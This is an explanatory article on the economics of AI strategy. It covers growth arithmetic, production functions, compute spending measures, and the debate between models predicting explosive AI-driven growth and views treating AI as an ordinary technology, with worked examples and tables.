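# Economics for AI strategy: growth history, returns to scale and compute spending as a share of GDP

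## The economic ideas the argument rests on

AI strategy is the study of what companies, governments and safety researchers should do about artificial intelligence (AI), given how fast it may advance and who will control it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of the field's vocabulary, lists several published definitions. One covers how humanity can best manage the move to a world with advanced AI. Another is closer to policy, and gives as an example the choice between AI in a few hands and AI in many. The survey uses the term "strategic parameters" for the facts about the world that determine which interventions make sense, including when advanced AI arrives and what range of organisations builds it. Economics is relevant to both of these, and to the speed of change afterwards.

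The arrival date depends partly on money. Developers have improved their systems largely by training them with more compute (the hardware used for AI, or the calculations it performs). The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training compute for leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Better chips account for only part of that growth. Developers have also had to buy or rent many more chips, so a limit on spending would slow progress unless better methods made up the difference.

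The speed of change after arrival matters a good deal for jobs policy. If AI displaces workers over many years, Sarma and colleagues reason, governments can watch wages and employment and respond to what they see. If displacement is sudden, retraining may not help, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time. Expanding unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for evidence before starting is relying on change being slow.

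The cost of training also limits how many developers can afford to compete. Regulators can deal with five companies far more easily than with five hundred, though five companies with no serious rivals are also a concern. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations. By August 2026 the leading laboratories were planning infrastructure that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, which Epoch AI judged to be well beyond their profits.

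### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the world. Economists correct both for inflation before comparing years, which is hard because products change in quality as well as price. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, gives the example of a new smartphone that costs more than the old one but is also more capable. He also notes that GDP largely misses the benefit people get from free search engines and chatbots.

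The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. If output grows at rate g, its doubling time T satisfies (1 + g)^T = 2, so T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). At 2% a year, output doubles in 35 years, at 3% in about 23, and at 30% in about 2.6. Over a decade, 2% growth adds 22% to output, while 30% growth multiplies it by nearly 14.

World output now grows at about 3% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times as fast. Other writers use doubling times. According to Sarma and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen.

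### The production function

Economists explain output by what goes into it. A common formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. It gives the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and economists often set it near one third.

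Take α = 1/3, A = 1, K = 8 and L = 27. Output is then 2 × 9 = 18. Adding 8 units of capital with no more workers raises output to 22.7, and 8 more raise it only to 26.0. These are diminishing returns to capital: the workers already have their hands full with the machines they have. Doubling capital and labour together gives a different result:

A (2K)^α (2L)^(1−α) = 2^α × 2^(1−α) × A K^α L^(1−α) = 2Y

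Output doubles exactly, from 18 to 36. With A fixed, then, the function has constant returns to scale, which means that output rises by the same factor as the inputs. If A doubles as well, output goes to 4Y, or 72. All the inputs have doubled and output has quadrupled, so returns to capital, labour and technology taken together are increasing. (The factor of exactly four comes from the way A enters this formula. The general argument needs only that output more than doubles.)

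Nobody can observe A directly, so statisticians measure output, capital and labour, and attribute the growth that capital and labour don't explain to total factor productivity (TFP), the usual stand-in for technology. Dividing the formula by L gives Y/L = A (K/L)^α, so output per worker can rise because each worker has more capital (capital deepening) or because A has risen. A boom in data-centre construction can therefore raise output per worker for a while without any gain in technology, and Sytsma warns that such a surge may mislead people about an economy's long-run course.

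The Cobb-Douglas form also fixes how easily capital can replace labour. Its elasticity of substitution, which measures this, is one, so enough capital can always make up for scarce labour. If the elasticity were below one, the scarce input would limit output however plentiful the other became.

To explain growth with the formula, economists add rules for how each input changes. Normally, people save part of what the economy produces and invest it in machines, so capital depends on output. In the simpler models, labour and technology grow at rates the economist chooses. Diminishing returns then prevent saving alone from sustaining growth, and in the long run output per person rises only because A does. Davidson describes more ambitious models in which technology, and sometimes population, also responds to output. Much of the dispute about AI is over what would happen if output could be invested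 in a substitute for labour as readily as it is now invested in machines.

### Why nobody has to buy an idea twice

When K and L doubled in the example above, A stayed the same, but the additional workers used it as fully as the first ones did. Romer, who later shared a Nobel prize in economics for this work, explained why this is possible in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). He argued that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. He contrasted a design with the ability to add. A person who can add can be in only one place at a time, and teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. Copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

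He illustrates this with a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. It can double its storage output by adding a second factory and another 100 workers, without designing the drive again. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours on design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make, two factories and 200 workers would produce twice as many drives, each holding 50% more. Doubling all the inputs would then triple the storage produced.

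Let output be F(A, X), where A is knowledge and X is all the rival inputs, such as machines, materials and workers' time. For any number λ above one, copying the factory gives F(A, λX) = λF(A, X). If more knowledge raises output at all, then F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer*, a review of this work, why income per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet could do the same for any number of workers. Patents and secrecy can keep people from using an idea, but the idea doesn't run out however many people use it.

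A trained AI model fits the description fairly well, because its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are non-rival. A developer can copy them to a second data centre for almost nothing, but the chips that run each copy are rival, as a factory is.

### Returns to scale and economies of scale

Returns to scale, in the sense used so far, describe a whole economy's production, while economies of scale describe a firm whose average cost falls as it produces more. People easily confuse the two, partly because both can come from the same source. Romer observes that a design is a fixed cost, which the firm pays once however many units it sells. If a developer spends $1 billion to create a model and $2 on computing for each unit of service, its average cost is $12 at 100 million units and $3 at a billion. A smaller rival with an equally good model cannot match the lower figure.

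The same example shows why competition makes it hard to fund new ideas. If rivals drove the price down to $2, revenue would cover only the computing, and the developer would never recover its billion dollars. Firms that create ideas for profit must be able to charge more than the cost of one extra unit, which requires some power over price.

An economy can have increasing returns even if no firm in it has a lasting advantage. This happens when ideas spread so quickly that other firms build on them before the originator can secure a lasting gain. One firm can also dominate a market in an economy that hardly grows. Evidence that AI will speed up growth is therefore not evidence that a few developers will control the technology.

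### Four measures of AI computing

Discussions of what AI costs often slide between four quantities, some of which differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

The smallest is the cost of one training run, usually the final run that produces a released model. Epoch AI counts the electricity used and the depreciation of the chips, servers and network equipment during the run. This is much less than the price of the hardware, which the developer can keep using afterwards. Sarma and colleagues estimate that, as of early 2026, the largest runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

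A developer's yearly compute bill is far larger than the cost of one final training run. It also covers experiments, generating artificial training data, models that are never released, and inference, which means running finished models for users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research and development compute. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI infers from press reports that research and training compute cost $4.1 billion and inference $2.7 billion. Judging the cost of staying at the frontier by the price of one run gives a figure roughly ten times too low.

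Capital expenditure, or capex, is a year's spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centres. Most of it comes from hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres), chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gives an expected total of nearly $700 billion for 2026, including some spending on leases, power contracts and upkeep. Capex and compute bills overlap, so adding them counts the same machines twice. For example, OpenAI rented nearly all its compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the capex behind its bill belonged to the owners of the data centres.

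Capex and rent also differ in timing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so capex is concentrated in the construction years, while tenants pay rent over the years of use. The compute share is yearly capital expenditure on AI computing divided by GDP. The choice of GDP matters because the same spending is about four times as large a share of American GDP as of world GDP.

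The last measure is the stock of hardware, meaning everything installed and working at a given moment. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million of these at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates was 10% to 15% of the world's supply. Constant yearly spending adds to the stock, but by a smaller percentage each year. If companies bought a million chips every year and none wore out, the stock would double in the second year, grow by half in the third and by a third in the fourth. Purchases have been rising fast, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

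### Three views of AI and growth

On the explosive-growth view, AI able to replace human labour would probably raise world growth about tenfold, to 30% a year or more. Output would then fund more AI workers as well as more machines, which would produce more output and more ideas. Davidson describes this feedback loop at length and rates explosive growth by 2100 as plausible but far from certain.

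On the ordinary-technology view, AI will affect growth about as much as earlier general technologies such as electricity and computers did. Its best-known proponents, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the economy to change slowly even if the technology advances quickly. Sarma and colleagues summarise their reasons as the time needed for organisations to adjust, regulators to give approval and the physical world to catch up.

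According to the bottleneck view, AI may raise growth a great deal, but slowly, because the tasks it does not improve limit output. As automated tasks get cheaper, economic growth depends more on the remaining tasks and on how far people can do without them.

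## The case that AI would raise growth tenfold

The argument for explosive growth starts from the observation that a country can spend part of its output on more machines but cannot buy more people. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it. In his account, labour was accumulable until about 1880, because bigger harvests fed a bigger population, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised later harvests. Then families in the richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, so higher output no longer led to more labour. Growth in those countries has been roughly steady since.

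AI could restore the loop. To illustrate this, Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job for less than a human worker costs, a scenario he admits is extreme. Total labour would then be human labour plus AI labour, and anyone with money could add more AI labour.

### Growth when output can buy labour

Take the production function Y = A K^α L^(1−α) and suppose that AI systems supply the labour, at a cost of c dollars for each system that does one person's work. (Human workers soon become a small part of the total, so the sum leaves them out.) The economy's capital, in the broad sense, is now W = K + cL. Each year people invest a share s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out:

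change in W = sY − δW

Hold technology fixed for the moment. If investors keep the same mix of machines and AI workers, doubling W doubles both K and L, so output doubles too. Output per dollar of capital, Y/W, therefore stays constant. Dividing by W gives the growth rate:

g = s(Y/W) − δ

The growth rate settles at the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus the depreciation rate. With a fixed human workforce, output per unit of capital would fall as machines accumulated. It doesn't fall when AI does the work, because the workforce grows along with the machines.

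In a toy example with invented numbers, a machine costs $30,000 and does $60,000 of work a year, people reinvest a quarter of output, and a quarter of the machines wear out each year. A hundred machines produce $6 million, of which $1.5 million buys 50 new ones. Since 25 old ones wear out, the next year starts with 125, which is growth of 25%. At that rate the economy doubles in about three years, and consumption grows just as fast. The growth rate depends heavily on the price of the machine. At $20,000, the same $1.5 million would buy 75 machines and growth would be 50%. At $60,000, it would buy only enough to replace the 25 that wear out, and growth would be zero.

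If technology improves so that A doubles, the same machine does $120,000 of work a year and growth jumps to 75%. Whether A rises fast enough to keep accelerating growth depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive the condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Suppose output grows at a steady rate g and people spend fixed shares of it on research and on capital, so that both kinds of spending also grow at g. Let r be the percentage growth in A that comes with each 1% of growth in research spending. Let d be the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in all the other inputs that money can buy. Output then grows at rg + dg, which equals g only if r + d = 1. If the sum is greater than one, output grows faster than g and growth accelerates.

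The estimate of r, about 0.32, comes from a study of the US economy. When workers are human, money can buy only machines, so d is about 0.3 and r + d is about 0.62. Growth then can't feed on itself, and its long-run rate depends on population growth, which fits the past century fairly well. When AI supplies the labour, d rises to one and r + d rises to about 1.32.

### Three drivers

This accelerating loop between output and ideas is the first of three drivers that Erdil and Besiroglu identify. Davidson also uses it, and both works rely on the claim that the same loop sped up growth before 1900, as in David Roodman's much-debated fit of a hyperbolic curve to world output.

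The second driver is the growth of the AI workforce, which could be very fast even if technology stood still. Erdil and Besiroglu put actual prices into the formula for g. They assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second by one published estimate, which would cost roughly $15,000 on 2023 hardware. The average American worker produces far more than that, over $100,000 a year. With technology at the American level, each dollar of capital would yield about $1.50 of output a year, compared with about 29 cents in the United States in 2019. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough for 30% annual growth.

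That last figure wrongly leaves out depreciation, even though Erdil and Besiroglu's price for computing assumes that chips last three years. With 30% depreciation, the required saving rate is 40%, which they note some East Asian countries have reached. The estimate of the brain's computation matters even more. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computation, the same formula would give growth of only 6% before depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold increase in a little over eight years. They leave out the cost of robot bodies.

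In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks, compared with six months for the toy machine above. To estimate how fast an economy of such machines could grow, he uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that if machines did all the work and the industries reinvested what they made, production would double roughly every year with no new technology, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, production would still double every 20 months.

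Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow this growth, because they are a small part of what the economy makes. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, investors put 70% of their money into AI workers whatever the price, so price affects growth far more. Binder's approach looks more realistic on this point. But he measures physical output, and the prices of manufactured goods would collapse in such an economy, so the output of steel and machinery could double without GDP doubling. His result is therefore not directly a forecast of explosive growth as Davidson defines it.

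The third driver is a one-off jump in output from automating most tasks within a short time, which could be enormous even if growth later returned to normal. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, people move to the remaining 10%, and output rises 100-fold. That is growth of about 30% a year if the rise takes 17 years, or 12% if it takes 40. They trust this argument least, partly because it assumes practically unlimited AI labour. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. How much the unautomated tasks would limit output is also disputed.

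### What might prevent it

Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth. They use "unlikely" to mean a 10% to 33% chance and "very unlikely" to mean a 1% to 10% chance.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains give every country a reason to allow it |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | There is room for about a hundredfold expansion |
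| Automation takes too long | 10–33% | Even a slow transition should take 30 to 40 years |
| AI is too unreliable to use unsupervised | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past GDP estimates show little consistent bias |
| Research gets too hard | 1–10% | More AI workers raise output without new ideas |
| Customers insist on human providers | 1–10% | This probably applies to only 5–10% of tasks |
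| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics sets a ceiling | 1–10% | The economy is still very far below it |

They expect AI regulation to be closer to nuclear arms control, which is patchy, than to the regulation of nuclear power. They cite England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament had dropped the bans by the 1840s. The comparison is limited because a loom is much easier to hide than a large data centre, though they expect the hardware needed for AI to shrink over time.

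Erdil and Besiroglu's reply to the objection that automation could be slow only narrowly reaches the threshold of 30% growth a year. They consider a ten-thousandfold rise in output, which averages 12% a year over 80 years and almost exactly 30% over 35 years, the middle of their range for a slow transition. However, they argue that the growth would come late and fast, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones limiting output.

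Delays in investment would similarly reduce growth. The paper shows that if the lag is about one divided by the growth rate the economy would otherwise have, growth falls to roughly 60% of that rate. An economy headed for 30% growth would instead grow at about 19% with a lag of a little over three years. The paper treats this reduction as minor next to the other uncertainties, but it is enough to take growth below the threshold.

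Nine objections can add up even if each one is weak. If they were independent, the ranges in the table would imply a 9% to 57% chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are far from independent, because very capable AI would help people get around several obstacles at once, while disappointing AI would leave several in place. They rate explosive growth "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33% to 66%.

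The paper is less clear about what those odds apply to. In the introduction, they are the odds that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen by 2100. In the discussion, they are the odds of explosive growth if AI first automates nearly everything, which is the claim the paper argues for. Davidson distinguishes the two. He puts the odds of explosive growth at more than a third if AI can replace human workers, and the odds that such AI arrives in time at more than 30%, so the overall odds are more than 10%.

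### The knife-edge objection

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objects that all this follows trivially from a fragile assumption. Once AI labour counts as capital, output is proportional to capital. But if the exponent on capital is slightly below one, diminishing returns set in and growth eventually dies away, and if it is slightly above one, output becomes infinite in a finite time. He thinks a forecast shouldn't depend on the exponent being exactly one.

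Growth is sensitive to the exponent, but mostly in the very long run. If the exponent in the machine example is 0.95 and technology is fixed, the stock of machines grows at 25% a year at first, 20% once it is ten times as large, and 15% once it is a hundred times as large. Hammond is right that growth fades, but it does so only after the world has changed radically.

With technology improving, growth accelerates for any d above 0.68, which is a wide range. Steady exponential growth in this model requires an exact value of d, since r + d must equal one. Davidson makes the same point about growth theory in general, citing a 2007 proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a broad class of models gives constant exponential growth only if some parameter takes one particular value. A century of steady growth still needs explaining, and Davidson's preferred explanation is population growth, which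 nobody expects to continue at the same pace.

Hammond has a stronger argument when he doubts that r and d would stay at their current values. He expects the return to research to drift towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. He also argues that increasing returns in one firm do not add up to increasing returns for a country, because new firms and products split the research effort, and an idea for making pizza may not help with making hamburgers. Davidson examined a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which new firms dilute research just enough to keep growth steady. It changed his view only slightly, because it implies that firms multiply faster than people and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity.

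Besiroglu says in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* that studies of the US economy find constant returns to capital and labour, or slightly worse, which puts d well above 0.68. But those studies describe an economy of human workers with plenty of land and energy, so they are weak evidence about one a hundred times larger. The knife-edge objection is wrong about the mathematics, but these studies don't rule out the bottlenecks that motivate it.

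Hammond also asks who would buy the output if its owners spent everything on more machines. The owners wouldn't have to do that, since people in the toy example consume three-quarters of output every year. It also isn't obvious that people would run out of things to want. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply GDP many times.

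### How much human labour AI still needs

All these calculations assume that output can buy labour without drawing on human workers anywhere in the supply chain, which is not possible at present. An AI engineer who writes online as ParrotRobot, and who is not an economist, argued in 2026 that we should measure this reliance on human workers. The argument depends on AI services' share of the economy and on how much of their cost is human labour, counting the whole supply chain from chip design to power stations. Many people track the growth of AI services, but the engineer found no serious attempt to estimate the labour in their supply chain.

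This argument takes the Industrial Revolution as its model. Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750, yet land rents stayed nearly flat, which suggests that land had stopped limiting output as coal replaced fuels that had to be grown. If AI were similarly removing labour as a limit on output, labour's share of income should be falling, but it has not fallen much so far in the 2020s.

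In a Cobb-Douglas economy, an input's exponent equals its share of income. The formula for accelerating growth therefore suggests that, with r at 0.32, human labour and anything else that money can't multiply would together have to receive less than about 32% of income. Labour alone now receives 65% to 70% of world output, according to Besiroglu. The AI supply chain could fall below the 32% threshold well before the rest of the economy.

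Counting only the labour that builds data centres would understate how much human work goes into AI computing capacity. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* uses a figure of about five person-years of skilled trade work per megawatt of new data-centre capacity, or 5,000 person-years for a one-gigawatt site. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, that is $500 million, a little over 1% of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates such a site costs. Most of the human labour is in the price of the chips and of the machines that make them. ParrotRobot argues that skilled labour is a major part of the value of complex equipment, often the largest part, because a lot of engineering work goes into a small number of units.

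A high labour content therefore shows both that AI production still depends on people and that the equipment could become much cheaper if AI did their work. The trend in labour content would be more informative than a single estimate. Even workers who account for a small share of cost can seriously constrain production for a time. Fortune (2026) reports that American employers advertised nearly 600,000 jobs in the main skilled trades in a year when apprenticeships supplied about 150,000 new workers. More investment in chips would not remove the need for electricians, at least until robots can do the wiring.

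### What would come first

Proponents don't expect mass unemployment to be the first sign of this growth. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a period of AI-directed human labour before fully autonomous robot factories. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction, which would make manufactured goods more expensive at first and may well lead factories to hire more people. Total production would take several years to double, but robot output would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two.

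Factory employment and machinery prices would also rise in an ordinary investment boom, so they are poor evidence either way. Electricity growth is a better test. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, which an ordinary boom is unlikely to produce in a large economy. In China's fastest recent stretch, from 2004 to 2007, electricity grew about 14% a year, according to ParrotRobot.

In 2021 Davidson took the absence of such signs as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years. He has since been bolder about speed. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week. Erdil and Besiroglu, who left Epoch AI to start the company Mechanize, have been more cautious about dates. In 2025 they appeared on a podcast episode titled *AGI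 is Still 30 Years Away*, where Besiroglu argued that the term "intelligence explosion" is as misleading as calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion".

Other forecasts vary widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surged more easily than they had expected in GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation. Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI have said publicly that growth could reach 10% a year. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes figures of 10% to 15% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 30% or more from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Amodei's figure would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is at most half the rate Davidson calls explosive.

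Most of these statements are about how fast growth could become once AI can do people's work, so they don't show that proponents now think explosive growth is more likely than they did in 2021 or 2023. Grilo (2026) argues in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

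## The case that AI will affect growth as earlier technologies did

The models behind the explosive-growth view assume AI that can do almost any job. Economists who expect less growth usually start from the tasks AI can already do and estimate how much money it saves. The best-known of these estimates, from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is about 0.07% a year, too little to see in official statistics.

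### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu's calculation uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If one kind of work gets cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by that work's share of the economy times the percentage saved:

gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Suppose five of an economy's 100 workers do the bookkeeping. If new software lets four people do it, the fifth can make something else, and output rises by about 1%, which is 5% × 20%. Hulten's theorem makes it possible to estimate this gain without tracing the saving through the supply chain. It assumes competitive markets and is exact only for very small changes. It also implies that an excellent tool may do little for growth. Software that did all the bookkeeping at no cost would free only five workers, and output would rise by about 5%.

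Acemoglu started with an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the work in the American economy. He assumed that employers would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which makes the share of tasks affected 4.6%. He based the saving on two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, in which AI cut labour costs by an average of about 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. He then lowered the figure to 0.53%, because the work in both experiments is fairly easy to learn and AI would probably save less on harder tasks.

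All these inputs describe models from 2023 or earlier. The 23% figure looks especially doubtful because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a company has to pay to adapt a system to each task. Applying a general chatbot to a new task costs much less.

### Larger numbers in the same formula

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations and estimates a productivity gain of 1.5% by 2035. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects a much larger gain of about 20% over ten years. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in the leading models cut the time a task took by 8%. The paper projects that workers will become 175.1% more productive at the affected tasks, and multiplies this by the share of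 tasks affected (19.9%) and the labour share (57%).

That calculation mistakenly uses a productivity gain in a formula that requires a cost saving, which can never exceed 100%. Someone who is 175.1% more productive does the same work in 36% of the time, a saving of 64%. With that number the gain is 7.2%. The paper also assumes that employers use AI for every task it could affect. If they used it for only 23% of those tasks, as Acemoglu assumed, the gain would be 1.7%.

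The table shows what the formula gives with other inputs. The "larger saving" is 64% of labour costs, or 36% of all costs.

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| AI used for half the tasks it could affect | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| AI used for all of them, larger saving | 19.9% | 36% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
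| AI used for half of all tasks, larger saving | 50% | 36% | 18% | 1.7% |
| AI does all human work at no cost | 100% | 57% | 57% | 4.6% |

Evidence from 2026 supports the second row at most. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, two recent surveys show the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs rising towards 50%, while a third shows a fall. These surveys count anyone who uses it at all, so half the affected tasks is already a generous reading. Savings as large as those in the third row are a projection for the 2030s. (The theorem may understate gains of that size. If spending on the cheaper tasks kept its share of the total, the 7.2% would become about 12%.)

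On present evidence, Acemoglu's estimate may be too low by a factor of about two. It would be too low by a factor of more than ten if AI delivered the projected savings and employers used it for every task it could affect. Even then, AI would raise growth only about as much as an earlier technology did in a good decade.

The last row shows that Acemoglu's method could not have produced explosive growth, whatever numbers he used. Even if AI did all human work for free, the formula would give growth of less than 5% a year. It treats AI as a one-off saving on a fixed list of tasks and leaves out the feedback loops in Davidson's and Erdil and Besiroglu's models, in which output buys more AI workers and better ideas. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection about research in particular, arguing that even a modest shift towards research that relies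 on computing could double productivity growth and that Acemoglu dismisses the possibility in a sentence.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, distinguish two kinds of innovation. Some innovations raise growth while people adopt them, but the effect fades once everyone has them. General-purpose technologies and inventions that improve research itself raise growth for much longer. Acemoglu's formula assumes that AI is the first kind. Baily and his co-authors regard generative AI's effect on labour productivity as still uncertain.

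### Why the gains could take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that AI is an ordinary technology. They argue that its large economic effects will take decades. Developers first have to turn a model into a product. People then have to learn to use it well, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each stage takes time, and a more capable model speeds up only some of them, so the argument does not rely on a low estimate of what AI can do. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from delay is well known.

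Proponents of this view also argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back, because earlier software had already made them quick. In law, both sides of a case may use AI to produce more documents, which leaves their clients no better off.

Much of their evidence is about how little people use the AI available to them. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If each of those hours yields about a quarter more work, labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%. According to the guide, almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

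The barrier behind that last figure was poor product design, which OpenAI fixed quickly with one update. According to the guide, use of the thinking models rose dramatically once the company added a feature that chose the model automatically. Retraining doctors or rewriting liability law takes much longer.

### Electricity and computers

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. The economist Paul David studied how American factories adopted it, and Buteau summarises the findings. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and 3% of homes had electric light. Factories took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to become half electrified.

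Cost was only part of the reason. The technology publisher O'Reilly recounts in an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's work that early adopters of electric power gained little from it. They typically replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange machines in the order of the work, which required new buildings and differently trained workers. David linked these smaller motors to a rise of five percentage points in TFP growth between 1919 and 1929.

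Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor, and the boom had ended by the mid-2000s. Measured over several decades, growth in the richest countries stayed roughly steady as both technologies spread.

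Electricity is a better argument that AI's effect on growth will be long delayed than that it will be small. Five extra percentage points of growth for a decade would be remarkable if they spread beyond manufacturing. The comparison is also weak on timing, because electricity needed power stations and wiring in every building, while AI reaches people through computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think it has made adoption only slightly faster, because reorganisation is the slow part.

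Electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them, but AI may be able to help with its own adoption. Those who expect AI to affect growth as earlier technologies did reply that the main limits are regulation, institutions and users' habits, which a system that improved its own design would still face. This argument is persuasive for hospitals and building sites, but less so for software and AI research, where developers use what they build and few rules restrict adoption.

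Narayanan and Kapoor have since written about those two cases. In June 2026 they published an essay on why AI had not replaced software engineers and, in their view, would not. In August they reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The claim about AI research matters more for growth and is more likely to become outdated soon. In their guide, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

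### Nordhaus's tests

If growth were about to take off, other statistics should change too. The economist William Nordhaus identified several in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), using "singularity" to mean a point after which advances in computing make growth rise rapidly. Productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should climb towards 100% as machines replace workers, and capital goods should get cheaper at an increasing pace.

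The American data gave little sign of an approaching singularity, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of Nordhaus's paper. Productivity growth was slowing. The capital share was rising, but so gradually that it would take about a century to approach 100%. Prices of capital goods other than computers were falling only slowly. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

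Those data predate ChatGPT. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month with twelve indicators, three of them from Nordhaus. For each indicator, the researchers use data up to 2019 to simulate how far it would normally move from its 2010 level. They count a recent value above 95% of the simulations as strong evidence of transformation, and one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence.

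| Result on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
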